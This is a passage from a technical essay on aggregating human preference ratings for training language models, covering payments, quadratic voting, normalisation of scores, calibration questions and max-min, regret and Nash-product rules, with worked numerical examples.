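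When comparing people, the most important question is whether some exaggerate more than others, and Schmidt and Bijmolt report that few studies have examined this. The two analyses disagree about students. Murphy and colleagues associate student samples with more bias, though they can't separate this from the effect of answering in a group, while Schmidt and Bijmolt associate them with less. Either difference would affect how much weight the undergraduates among the five annotators received relative to the freelancers.

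Hired annotators also differ from shoppers in that they don't need the product. An annotator without the illness has to imagine what a correct medical answer would be worth to a patient. Whitfill and Slocum paid their annotators about 15 dollars an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. The bonuses may encourage care, but they also reward annotators for guessing the common answer instead of reporting an unusual preference.

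Users who care about the outcome have a reason to exaggerate when they don't have to pay anything. If one of a hundred users claims that a reply is worth 1,000 dollars, that claim adds 10 dollars to the average. Real charges can remove this incentive. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) tested such charges with Llama-2-7B. Groups could benefit from misreporting their preferences when training was free, but the charges made honest reports the best strategy. However, a charge deters a rich group less than a poor one with equally strong preferences, so wealth again influences the outcome.

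### Replacing the dollar with each person's spread

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's answers by the standard deviation of that annotator's answers, rather than adding up the dollar amounts directly. This is one of several ways to put ratings on a common scale. If the standard deviation is 10 dollars for Ines's answers and 1 dollar for Tom's, 10 dollars from Ines counts the same as 1 dollar from Tom.

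They justify this with a theorem that multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which model is best. But the theorem covers only a single preference and a single constant. Using a different constant for each annotator is harmless if the annotators all have the same preference and only express it on different scales. When their preferences conflict, the constants determine how much weight each annotator gets.

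The division removes the effect of wealth, along with any exaggeration that is the same for all of a person's answers. It also allows the inclusion of annotators who compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of giving an amount of money. But if Ines pays more because she has ten times as much at stake, the division removes that difference too. Dividing also requires assuming that the annotators saw similar mixtures of important and trivial pairs, because no two of them judged the same pair in the training data.

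### Equal budgets

Another common reply to the problem of wealth is to give everybody the same number of tokens. The best-known system for spending them is *quadratic voting*, in which casting $v$ votes on a question costs $v^2$ tokens. For example, 4 votes for one proposal, 3 against another and 1 for a third cost 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 tokens. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so someone who cares twice as much has reason to buy twice as many votes. According to Lalley and Weyl's *Quadratic voting*, only a quadratic price has this effect, and it maximises welfare if people value votes in proportion to what changing the outcome is worth to them.

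The original system used real money. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, analyse a version with equal budgets of credits, which removes the influence of wealth. It does so by fixing how much each person can have at stake in total. If every vote is equally likely to matter and unused credits are worthless, a person with a budget of $B$ and stakes $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ on the different questions does best to cast

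$$v_k = \sqrt{B}\;\frac{\Delta_k}{\sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \cdots}}$$

votes on question $k$. Apart from a constant, the denominator is the standard deviation of the person's stakes when they average zero. Equal budgets therefore lead to almost the same scale as Whitfill and Slocum's division.

Suppose Ines and Tom each have 25 credits to vote on whether a chatbot should be warmer and whether it should be briefer. Ines has ten times as much at stake as Tom on both questions.

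| | Stakes (warmer, briefer) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Tom | −0.4, 0.3 | −4, 3 |

Ines and Tom tie on warmth, although Ines would gain ten times as much as Tom would lose. Suppose the developer adds a question about medical caution, on which Tom's stake is 1.2 and Ines has none. Tom moves most of his credits there and has only about 1.5 votes left to cast against warmth, so Ines wins on warmth even though neither has changed their mind about it. A developer who decides which questions share a budget can therefore influence the answers.

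Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting satisfies a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, with or without a budget. But their definition holds the votes on existing options fixed when a new option appears. A voter who has spent their whole budget can't vote on the new option without taking credits from the existing ones.

Collusion is a serious weakness of quadratic voting. Suppose two people with 25 credits each care about different questions. Acting alone, each casts 5 votes on their own question. If they agree to cast 4 votes on their own question and 3 on the other person's, each still spends 25 credits, but both questions receive 7 votes instead of 5. A chatbot's users could organize to make the same trade on a much larger scale.

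## Putting people's ratings on one scale

Asking people to rate responses on a numerical scale is simpler than asking for payments or handing out voting credits, and it still records how strongly they feel. But one person's 70 may mean the same as another person's 85, so a developer has to put the ratings on a common scale before combining them.

### The PRISM ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The UK and US participants roughly matched their national populations by age, gender and ethnicity. In late 2023, 1,396 of the 1,500 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers asked them for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about a topic on which people around them disagreed. Up to four models answered each opening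 prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number.

Kirk and colleagues chose scores because scores can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. They also warned that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, and their main method for ranking the models mostly ignores the size of the scores. A model beats another if its score from the same person is more than about 5 points higher, and smaller gaps count as ties. The ranking is then based on an imaginary community that keeps switching models. At each step, the community considers a random rival and switches to it with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins against the current model. A model's final score is the long-run share of time the community spends with it. Even this method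 depends slightly on comparing scores between people, because someone who uses only a narrow part of the slider will produce more ties and have less influence.

The ranking depended on who took part and what they discussed. In random samples of 100 people, chance differences made it hard to rank the top ten models. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and the open model Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa. Another open model, Zephyr 7B, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite.

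Kirk and colleagues also had small groups pick the model they rated highest on average, then looked at how other people had rated it. Compared with representative groups of 100 Americans, groups of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that the whole US sample rated higher on average but non-white Americans rated lower. Average ratings are a fair measure only if everybody uses the slider in the same way. A second measure, how often people chose a model when they saw it, avoids that assumption and gave similar results. Even the most popular model among Americans was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside up to three others.

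### Why one ranking of models isn't enough

Someone who gives every model low scores may be a harsh judge, or the models may serve that person badly. Standardising each person's scores, as DARC does with each reward model's scores, corrects for harshness but also removes evidence that the models serve someone badly. Kirk and colleagues say their data don't let them distinguish the two explanations.

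In 40 cases, at least two people rated the same answer to the same prompt. Their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. For example, three people who asked whether God exists received the one-word answer "yes" and gave it 71, 17 and 17. When one person rated the same text more than once, the average gap was 5.8 points, partly because people usually saw the identical texts side by side and could easily match their scores. Still, three people gave the same polite greeting 1, 24 and 100. People are unlikely to feel that differently about a greeting, so most of that gap probably comes from how they used the slider.

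Despite these differences, the 21 models ranked in the same order by average raw score as by average standardised score. One reason is that the software chose models at random for each participant, so harsh judges lowered all models' scores about equally. Another is that a model's average reflects qualities most participants liked. For instance, longer answers tended to score higher, and refusals scored lower.

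Neither reason applies to a single prompt on which people disagree. Suppose 100 people compare two models on 20 prompts. Half of them use most of the slider, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and half use a narrow part of it, with a standard deviation of 10. On 19 prompts, everyone prefers the first model's reply by half their own standard deviation. On the last prompt, about abortion, the people who use most of the slider prefer the first model's reply by 30 points, and the others prefer the second model's by 20.

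| | Average lead in raw points | Average lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 19 ordinary prompts | First model by 10 | First model by 0.5 |
| The contested prompt | First model by 5 | Second model by 0.5 |
| All 20 prompts | First model by 9.75 | First model by 0.45 |

Both methods rank the first model higher overall, but they differ on which reply on abortion is better. A reward model has to score individual replies, so agreement on the models' averages is weak evidence that the choice of scale doesn't affect it.

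### Equal ranges or equal variances

*Range normalisation* rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1:

$$\tilde u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

Ranking options by the sum of these numbers is called *relative utilitarianism*. *Variance normalisation* instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, as in the standardised PRISM scores.

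The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived relative utilitarianism from axioms in 1999. Their result is about preferences between lotteries and replaces Arrow's independence condition with a weaker one, *independence of redundant alternatives*. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options. Under this condition, adding or removing a redundant option must not change how the others rank. A lottery can't be better for someone than its best outcome or worse than its worst, so a redundant option never changes anybody's range. Summing range-normalised utilities is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with equal treatment, continuity and weak Pareto-like conditions. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends the result to people who disagree about probabilities, with a rule that also averages their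 beliefs.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Dhillon and Mertens's theorem doesn't cover populations where some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences. When there are only two replies, the preferences of any two people who aren't indifferent must be either identical or exactly opposite.

The case for variance normalisation comes from philosophers who study how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Weighing theories against each other has the same mathematical form as weighing people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* starts from a principle of "equal say" and makes it precise in two ways:

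- *Distance from indifference.* Someone who gives every option the same utility has no influence on the choice. The say of anybody else is the distance between their list of utilities and the nearest list of that kind. For a fixed number of options, the ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. If distance means the largest single difference between the two lists, equal say means equal ranges instead.
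- *The value of a little more weight.* Starting from complete uncertainty about how much weight each theory has, one adds a tiny amount of weight to a single theory and measures how much better the resulting choices become according to that theory. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement the same for every theory.

The paper also gives an example against equal ranges. A decision-maker is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism that limits value to between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. The remaining 1% goes to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and under which other actions differ little. Equalising the ranges makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so the decision-maker must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their own family. Equal ranges give far more influence to a theory that sorts everything into two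 distant groups than to one that reserves its extreme values for rare cases.

The same thing can happen with annotators. In the following example, person 1 likes only one of four responses much, while person 2 rates two as good and two as bad. Both people's ratings already range from 0 to 1, but the standard deviations are 0.43 for person 1 and 0.50 for person 2.

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal standard deviations |
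|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Equalising the ranges picks B, and equalising the standard deviations picks A. (The last column doesn't subtract each person's average, since that would lower every total by the same amount.) An even split between the two ends of a scale gives the scale's largest possible standard deviation, so variance normalisation reduces person 2's influence. Whether that is right depends on whether person 1 gains more from A than person 2 gains from B, which the ratings don't show.

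### How the rated responses change the result

Both methods measure a person's scale from the responses that person happened to rate. In the next table, that set is different, but everyone's utilities for A and B are the same. Person 1 rates response E 0, and person 2 detests it, with a utility of −1.

| Responses rated | Equal ranges pick | Equal standard deviations pick |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B | A |
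| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, B, C and an exact paraphrase of B | B | A |
| A, B, C, D, E | A | A |

Variance normalisation, like the Borda rule, is sensitive to duplicates. Adding a paraphrase of B splits person 2's ratings evenly, which raises their standard deviation, and B no longer wins. The paraphrase doesn't affect range normalisation because it leaves each person's highest and lowest ratings unchanged. But adding E doubles person 2's range, which halves the weight of their preference for B over A. A then wins, even though nobody would pick E, since both people prefer A to it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with the general point that options nobody would pick can change the result under range normalisation.

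A developer also has to decide whether to measure each person's scale separately for every prompt or across many prompts. Measuring it prompt by prompt, as DARC does, treats every prompt as equally important to everyone. It can also produce cycles, because both methods amount to a majority vote when there are only two replies.

Measuring each person's scale across many prompts allows for different stakes but, as with payments, requires everyone to face a similar mix of prompts. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. Someone who asked mainly about topics on which the models gave very different answers could have a large standard deviation for that reason alone, and standardising would then give each of their preferences less weight.

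Normalising protects against the simplest form of manipulation. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that it stops people from overshadowing others by reporting enormous numbers. People can still gain by giving false ratings, though. In the four-response example, person 2 could get B instead of A under variance normalisation by falsely rating D at 0. That would lower person 2's standard deviation and raise B's total to 2.43, just above A's. The paper also acknowledges another motive for normalising, which it calls "a trick of the trade". Good bounds on distortion, like those for pooled choices, generally need a limit on utilities.

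As with payments, normalising removes any real difference in stakes. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), one person values an item at 100 dollars and another at 50, but a rule that ignores each person's scale has to treat the two people alike.

People may normalise ratings for different reasons. They may believe that the normalised numbers show how much each person has at stake. They may think it unfair to give anyone more say than others, even someone with more at stake. Or they may think that the stakes can't be compared and want a workable compromise. A developer who holds either of the last two views can defend the result as an equal division of influence, but not as an estimate of average utility.

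### Different common units

Caradonna and Raines approach the problem from the other direction, by asking when people's utilities already share a unit. The commodity in their simplest example is one such unit, but any change to the options will do if it comes in amounts and raises everyone's utility by the same number. If $\varphi_t(x)$ is option $x$ after $t$ units of the change, the requirement is

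$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t \quad \text{for every person } i$$

A planner who compares gains and losses only in this unit and accepts independence, Pareto and equal treatment must rank options by the sum of utilities. The older theorem reached the same conclusion but assumed that people's units were comparable.

For lotteries, more than one change can serve as the unit. Suppose Ines's utilities for an excellent reply, an adequate reply and no reply are 10, 2 and 0, and Tom's are 4, 2 and 0. A developer has to choose between a system that always gives an adequate reply and one that gives an excellent reply a third of the time and no reply otherwise.

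| Change that serves as the unit | Total for the adequate reply | Total for the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move probability from no reply to an excellent reply | 0.70 | 0.67 | Adequate reply |
| Move probability from no reply to an adequate reply | 2.00 | 2.33 | Gamble |
| Raise the probabilities of all replies in proportion, at the expense of no reply | 1.39 | 1.49 | Gamble |

Moving one percentage point of probability from no reply to an excellent one raises Ines's expected utility by 0.10 and Tom's by 0.04. To count these gains as equal, the developer must divide her utilities by 10 and his by 4, which gives relative utilitarianism. The same shift from no reply to an adequate one raises both by 0.02, so counting these gains as equal requires no rescaling. Adding the original numbers is then one of the weighted sums that Harsanyi's theorem allows. The change in the last row multiplies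 each person's gain over no reply by the same factor, so it adds the same amount to the logarithm of each gain. The sum of these logarithms ranks options as the Nash product does.

The result shows that adding up different people's utilities isn't always meaningless. It also rules out some sums, because many sets of utility numbers have no common unit. But all three rows meet the theorem's conditions and they don't all favour the same system, so someone still has to choose the unit on economic or moral grounds. Caradonna and Raines say this too, and they don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel.

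Their requirement is also hard to meet when people want opposite things, because a common unit has to be an improvement for everyone. If the only options are a warm reply and a blunt one, any shift of probability that pleases Ines displeases Tom, so no common unit exists. Adding "no reply" as a third option, which both dislike, creates several possible units, and the developer's choice among them determines how much weight each person's ratings get.

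### Measuring how people use a scale

Researchers who study happiness have the same problem with survey answers. They usually either standardise each person's answers, which confuses differences in how people use the scale with real differences in happiness, or ask people to rate the well-being of an imaginary person described in a short text, called an anchoring vignette. Critics such as the economist Angus Deaton object that readers may imagine the unstated details differently, often by assuming that the person's life resembles their own.

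Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, used *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everybody. They asked 18, each with a slider from 0 to 100. Nine were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is or how curved a line is, and nine were vignettes about fairly concrete matters, such as a person's memory. The questions came in groups of three: a low, a middle and a high case. The same survey asked 33 questions about the respondents' own well-being. It was completed by 5,970 US residents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 3,358 gave full background details and passed the quality checks.

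People who gave higher numbers for the circles and lines also tended to report higher well-being. The correlation was only 0.12, but ratings of a grey circle should be unrelated to happiness. The correlation was 0.39 for vignettes, perhaps partly because respondents filled in the details from their own lives.

A straight line described the differences in scale use well. In simplified form, a person's report is

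$$r_i = 60 + \alpha_i + \beta_i\,(w - 60)$$

where $w$ is what the average respondent would report in the same situation. The *shifter* $\alpha_i$ moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the *stretcher* $\beta_i$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. The shifters had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of the stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Something that the average respondent rates 80 would get a 68 from a person at the lower end of that range and a 92 from a person at the upper end, even if neither had any shift. Age, income, education and other background facts explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of that in stretchers, so correcting by demographic group would miss most of it.

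To check the method, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height on the slider and also to give it in feet and inches. If everyone used the slider identically and answered without error, people whose heights differed by one standard deviation would give ratings that also differed by one standard deviation. The ratings differed by 0.49 standard deviations before the correction and 0.85 after it. For weight, the figure rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The corrected ratings match people's actual height and weight much more closely, though the improvement comes from removing random error as well as differences in scale use.

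The correction also cut the variance of reported well-being by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error and only a fifth from correcting for differences in how people use the scale. Much of the disagreement in a set of ratings may therefore be noise that rescaling people's answers would not remove. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, the reviewer Caspar Kaiser praised the method as a major innovation but wanted it tested on more diverse and reliable samples.

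### Calibration for ratings of responses

A developer could add calibration questions to a feedback project, using items on which tastes don't matter. Ordinary chatbot replies wouldn't work, because if Ines gives a warm reply 90 and Tom gives it 40, they may just have different tastes. Grey circles would work, and so might passages with a known number of factual errors, which annotators would rate only for accuracy. The developer would have to assume that people use the slider the same way for these items as for replies. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to different kinds of question, so items very unlike chatbot replies would probably correct only part of the problem.

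Each annotator would also have to answer a good number of them. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.38. Correcting a person's rating means dividing by their estimated stretcher, which can produce extreme results when the estimate is close to zero. Stretchers seem stable, with nearly 90% of their variation persisting over about seven weeks, so a developer could collect the answers gradually from regular annotators. Shifters are less stable, at around 50%, but they matter less when the same person rates all the replies to a prompt, because the shift cancels out when the replies are compared.

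Benjamin and colleagues avoid correcting individuals and estimate averages for the whole population directly. This suits a reward model, which needs the average rating of each reply. In their model, the error in a raw average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}[w_i] = \mathrm{Cov}(\beta_i, w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s rating on the common scale. As with choice noise, then, differences in scale use distort the average only if they are correlated with people's opinions of the reply. Suppose that on the common scale half the population would rate a reply 80 and the other half 40, for an average of 60. If its admirers have stretchers of 1.4 and its critics have stretchers of 0.6, they report 88 and 48, and the raw average is 68. A second reply that everyone would rate 65 still averages 65, so the raw ratings put the two replies in the wrong order.

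To estimate this correlation for a contested reply, a developer needs ratings from many people who have also answered the calibration questions. PRISM rarely has more than one person's rating of the same reply, so a developer with similar data would have to use ratings of similar replies to similar prompts.

Even a perfect correction would only convert each rating into the one an average annotator would have given in the same situation. Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling their corrected numbers "true" well-being because that would require further philosophical assumptions. Corrected ratings of chatbot replies are even further from measuring well-being, since a user's rating of a reply's quality may not reflect how much the reply matters to them. Two users' corrected ratings may both be 40 for one answer and 80 for another, even though one user was idly curious and the other was deciding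 whether to go to hospital.

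## Protecting the worst-off group

A reply with the highest average utility can still serve some people badly, and measuring the average more accurately doesn't help them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible, to groups of annotators. It fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains a single policy by repeatedly improving it for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward.

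### The case against a single reward

Pooling choices averages the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 20% of annotators pick the blunt reply 90% of the time and the other 80% pick it 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%, which is 14 percentage points from the majority's rate and 56 from the minority's.

Chakraborty and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on a group's *alignment gap*, which is how much worse the group does under the trained policy than under the best policy for that group alone. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

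This result, which they call an impossibility result for single rewards, seems to be more about weighting groups by their share of the data. If two groups want different things, any single policy used for both leaves a gap for at least one of them, including the policy their own method produces. A single reward could also produce that policy. Standard training gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the reward $r = \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ produces any chosen policy $\pi$. By the minimax theorem, the policy that maximises the lowest group reward is also the best policy for some weighted average of the groups' rewards.

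### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The developer chooses how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model per group. The developer then assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest combined probability to that annotator's choices, refits each model to the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This is a form of *expectation–maximisation*, a standard method for finding hidden groups in data. The method requires a record of which choices came from the same person.

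If $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward, the training objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and updates the policy to raise it.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on simulated preferences. In the smaller experiment, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, wrote film reviews. The 80% majority preferred positive reviews, and the 20% minority preferred short ones. Standard training made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. The two preferences hardly conflict, since a review can easily satisfy both.

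The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences. It covered three pairs of groups, with 30 annotators per group for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every annotator to the correct group. A single reward model matched one group's preferences on 70% of test pairs when the two groups were equal in size, but on only 42% when the other group was ten times as large. The next table shows how often each trained policy beat the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences. The larger group comes first where the sizes differ.

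| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The difference from the last column is large, but MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on equal groups, so that comparison changes both the method and the data. Compared with a single reward trained on equal groups, the group that did worse gained 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The gains are all in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence that the max-min step helps beyond balancing the data.

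### The missing constant

Suppose the reward models give these scores to two responses:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 |

If the policy must pick one response, the rule picks B. Now add 5 to both of group 2's scores:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 |

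The rule now picks A, although the two sets of scores predict the same choices. Each group's reward has its own arbitrary constant, as with the separate models for Ines and Tom. A different choice formula wouldn't help, because the constant also cancels throughout the wider family of models that Halpern and colleagues describe, in which the probability of a choice is some increasing function of the difference in scores.

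A policy can also randomise. If it gives A with probability $p$ and we ignore the penalty for drift, group 1's average score is $1+p$ and group 2's is $3-3p$. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, at $p = 1/2$. If we add $c$ to group 2's scores, the best probability becomes $p = (2+c)/4$, if that lies between 0 and 1. The data fit every value of $c$ equally well, but raising $c$ from −2 to 2 takes the policy from always giving B to always giving A.

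The constant doesn't affect how the algorithm sorts annotators into groups, because that step compares predicted choices. But it can change which group appears to have the lowest reward, since neither of Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithms first puts the groups' rewards on a common zero. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network might end up with similar constants, but fitting them doesn't guarantee it. The earlier result that maximin needs comparable levels therefore matters in practice.

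### Choosing a zero point

A developer could pick a *reference response*, such as a refusal, and measure each group's gain over it. This cancels the constant, which is in both scores. Suppose group 1 scores a refusal 0 and an older model's reply 0.5, while group 2 scores the refusal −2 and the older model's reply 0.

| Zero point | Group 1's gains (A, B) | Group 2's gains (A, B) | Lowest gain (A, B) |
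|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2, 1 | 2, 5 | 2, 1: A wins |
| Older model's reply | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 3 | 0, 0.5: B wins |

Each zero point gives a definite answer, but the answers differ. Using a refusal as the zero point assumes that a refusal leaves both groups equally well off, which is doubtful for a medical question if one group can easily see a doctor and the other can't.

The developer could instead set each group's zero at its average score under the *reference policy*, which can be computed from the existing reward models. The rule would then help the group that has gained least from training. That group is the worst off only if the reference policy serves all groups equally well, which a developer worried about neglected groups has reason to doubt.

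A common zero still leaves the unit open. The scores are in units of choice noise, so a group whose members answer carelessly has small fitted gains. As long as gains are positive, that makes the group look worse off than it is, and the rule favours it. (When a developer adds up rewards, carelessness has the opposite effect and costs a group influence.)

### Regret and the Nash product

*Minimax regret* doesn't need a common zero because it compares each group's score only with the highest score available to that group. The difference is the group's regret, and the rule picks the response whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, the largest regret is 3 under A (for group 2) and 1 under B (for group 1), so the rule picks B. Adding 5 to all of group 2's scores would not change its regrets or the choice.

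The alignment gap in Chakraborty and colleagues' theory is a regret of this kind, so the constant cancels there too. If they had trained the policy to minimise the largest alignment gap instead of maximising the lowest reward, the constant wouldn't have mattered. Chidambaram and co-authors combine their policies using a rule that does limit the largest regret.

Comparing regret across groups still requires a common unit. If we divide group 2's scores by ten, its regret under A falls from 3 to 0.3, and A wins. Regret also depends on which other options are available. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that a bound on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. Suppose we add a response C that group 1 scores 6 and group 2 scores −10. Group 1's best score rises from 2 to 6, so its regret becomes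 4 under A and 5 under B. The largest regrets are then 4 for A, 5 for B and 13 for C, so adding C changes the winner from B to A.

The *Nash product* has the opposite requirements. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) applies it to the rewards of several parties. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains a version that multiplies the parties' gains over their own lowest rewards. If the policy gives A with probability $p$, group 1 gains $p$ over its worst response and group 2 gains $3(1-p)$. The product is highest at $p = 1/2$, and multiplying group 2's scores by a hundred would not change that.

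This version measures each group's gain relative to its least favourite response. Suppose we add a response that group 1 scores 1, the same as B, and group 2 scores −3. Group 2's gain is now $6-3p$, and the product $p(6-3p)$ is highest at $p = 1$. Adding a response that the policy never gives has moved it from an even split to always giving A.

| Rule | Zero point | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Not needed | Common to all groups |
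| Highest minimum reward | Common to all groups | Common to all groups |
| Smallest maximum regret | Each group's own best option | Common to all groups |
| Nash product | A benchmark for each group | Not needed |

### Rules between the average and the minimum

Park and colleagues consider a whole family of rules for combining the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ of $N$ people:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

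The formula is defined as the plain average at $\alpha = 0$. It approaches the lowest reward as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as $\alpha$ rises towards infinity. When $\alpha$ is negative, the formula gives the entropic value that DARC uses to choose between candidate responses.

Park and colleagues justify the family with six conditions. Four are familiar from the theorems on comparing people: a strict Pareto condition, equal treatment, continuity, and the condition that people who are indifferent between two options don't affect how those options rank. Park and colleagues add the transfer principle and translation independence. Under the transfer principle, moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it makes their rewards more equal. Under translation independence, adding constants to people's rewards doesn't change the ranking.

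These two conditions exclude more of the family than Park and colleagues suggest. A positive $\alpha$ gives higher scores to unequal rewards, which contradicts the transfer principle, and transfers do not change the average. Their statement of translation independence also lets the constant differ from person to person, and only the average satisfies that version. The next table applies the family to the two groups and gives the scores of A and B.

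| $\alpha$ | Scores as fitted | Group 2 raised by 5 | Group 2 lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | 0, 1: B | 2, 1: A | −5, −2: B |
| −1 | 0.57, 1.57: B | 2.64, 1.69: A | −4.31, −1.36: B |
| 0 | 1, 2: B | 3.5, 4.5: B | −1.5, −0.5: B |
| 1 | 1.43, 2.43: B | 4.36, 7.31: B | 1.31, 0.36: A |

For the other members, the condition has to mean adding the same constant to everyone's rewards. They therefore need reward levels that are comparable across people, while the average needs only comparable units. Intermediate values such as −1 also need a fixed unit, as DARC does.

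During training, Park and colleagues subtract the reference policy's reward after combining people's rewards. The subtraction therefore doesn't set a common zero, and differences between people's constants remain.

Park and colleagues also propose asking people for probabilities instead of choices. An annotator who somewhat prefers the warm reply might give it 0.6 and the blunt reply 0.4. Since each person's probabilities must add up to one, there is no free constant. The rule for a very negative $\alpha$ takes the lowest probability anyone gives each response and rescales the results to add up to one. This treats a probability of 0.2 as equally bad for everyone who reports it. They present a proof that combining probabilities is equivalent to combining rewards if everyone's rewards have the same lower bound, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that the sum of $e^{r_i}$ over the responses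 is the same for everyone.

Rules that protect the worst-off are also easy to manipulate. In an example by Park and colleagues, one annotator gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while every other annotator gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The rule takes the lowest probability for each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to sum to 1, so the result is one third and two thirds. If the first annotator instead reports 0.87 and 0.13, the result becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which is that person's real opinion. This works regardless of how many other annotators there are. Park and colleagues design charges that remove the incentive to lie, but charging people always brings difficulties.

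The experiment used five values of $\alpha$ on summaries of Reddit posts. The rewards measured accuracy, coverage and coherence, so the "groups" were criteria rather than people. The paper presents sample summaries for each value but does not measure whether any group benefited.

### Measuring each group against its own best

Developers can also use what a chatbot knows about its users from their accounts to give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) introduces *groupwise learning from human feedback*, in which the developer names the groups in advance and a user may belong to several.

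Their benchmark for each group is the best fixed lottery, the set of response probabilities that would give its members the highest average utility if all of them received it. A group's distortion is the average utility under that lottery divided by the average utility its members actually get. This can be below 1 because the policy can treat members of the same group differently.

The algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for all the groups they belong to. After the user compares two responses, the algorithm updates all of those groups. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training. With enough data, no fixed lottery wins more than about half its comparisons against this policy within any named group. Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population then holds for each named group, so at $\beta = 5$ the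 upper bound on each group's distortion approaches 2.53. The guarantee for a group depends on how many of its members gave feedback, so a group that makes up 1% of users needs ten times as many users overall as one that makes up 10%. Adding more groups increases the requirement only slightly.

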